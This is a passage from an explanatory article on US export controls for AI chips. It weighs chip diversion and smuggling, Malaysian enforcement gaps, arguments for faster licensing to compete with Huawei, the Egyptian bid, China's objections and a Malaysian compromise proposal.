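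There is good reason to worry about diversion. The Commerce Department said its November rule would stop companies from getting around existing limits "through remote computing arrangements". The rule followed reports that the department had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. If a supplier can't keep track of its chips, it has a weak case for selling many more to countries with poor records.

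Those countries may not be able to track the chips either. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that officials were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of who was buying the chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he had asked Washington for the importers' names. A new licence requirement won't stop much smuggling if officials in the receiving country don't know where the chips went.

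Critics of tighter controls also doubt that they would hold China back for long. In May 2025, Fortune quoted the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another American think tank, as calling it "unrealistic" to expect an American lead of more than a year or two, even with very aggressive controls. But a year or two is valuable if AI is improving fast, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to be three to four years behind Nvidia's in 2030. It is harder to judge whether the extra time is worth the customers American companies lose while they wait for licences.

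### Make it easier to buy American

Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, thinks the United States is losing customers because of the controls. In the Washington Examiner's *America’s sanctions are now China’s Huawei sales pitch* (2026), he argues that slow and unpredictable licensing leads buyers to look elsewhere. He says a replacement only has to meet their immediate needs, and their money and experience then help the supplier improve it. He cites GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that runs efficiently on Chinese hardware, as an example of Chinese technology catching up.

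Stout accepts that the controls have slowed Huawei and given the United States valuable time, and he doesn't want to abolish them. He wants faster, more predictable licences for American companies, along with financing and technical support to match China's. Huawei became a leading telecoms supplier by starting in markets that Western companies had neglected, and he thinks it could do the same with AI.

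That history is a reason for concern, but Egypt is a weak example of licensing driving a customer away. TheCUBE Research says the licence requirement had not been a barrier there because American companies sold so little. No American supplier is known to have lost an Egyptian order while waiting for permission. The Gulf states still chose Nvidia after waiting a long time for licences. Kenya didn't get its data centre, even though it needed no licence. Financing might therefore help more than faster licensing in poorer countries. Stout concedes that the Egyptian bid alone "provides little evidence" about the control system as a whole.

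Easier licences would also give Washington less say over how buyers use the chips. That may be a reasonable trade-off for an ordinary commercial data centre, but licence conditions would be one of the few safeguards available for a system that could identify most of Egypt's population.

### China's objection

The Chinese government objects to American pressure on principle. The Ascend warning came days after the United States and China agreed to a tariff truce in Geneva, Broadband Breakfast reported, and China's commerce ministry complained that the warning would damage long-term cooperation. In September 2026 Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other".

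Beijing's best argument is that Washington has no right to interfere in a sale between Huawei and Egypt. Neither party is American, and the United States is trying to control the chips anywhere in the world based on a claim about how they were made. Many governments that don't particularly like China could agree.

The US replies that Huawei probably needed American technology to make the chips and didn't have permission to use it. China has claimed similar powers itself. In October 2025 it announced licensing rules for some foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths, though it suspended them a month later, and it has since proposed controls on AI exports. Beijing's complaint is therefore more convincing as a defence of the buyer's right to choose than as a general objection to export controls.

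Anwar has proposed a rough compromise, though he was discussing factories in Malaysia, not which chips the government should buy. Washington could set conditions for American companies but not for Chinese ones. He said it would be up to China whether to impose the same conditions on its own companies, according to The Straits Times. Applied to AI chips, his rule would let the United States decide who can buy from Nvidia but leave Malaysia or Egypt free to buy from Huawei.
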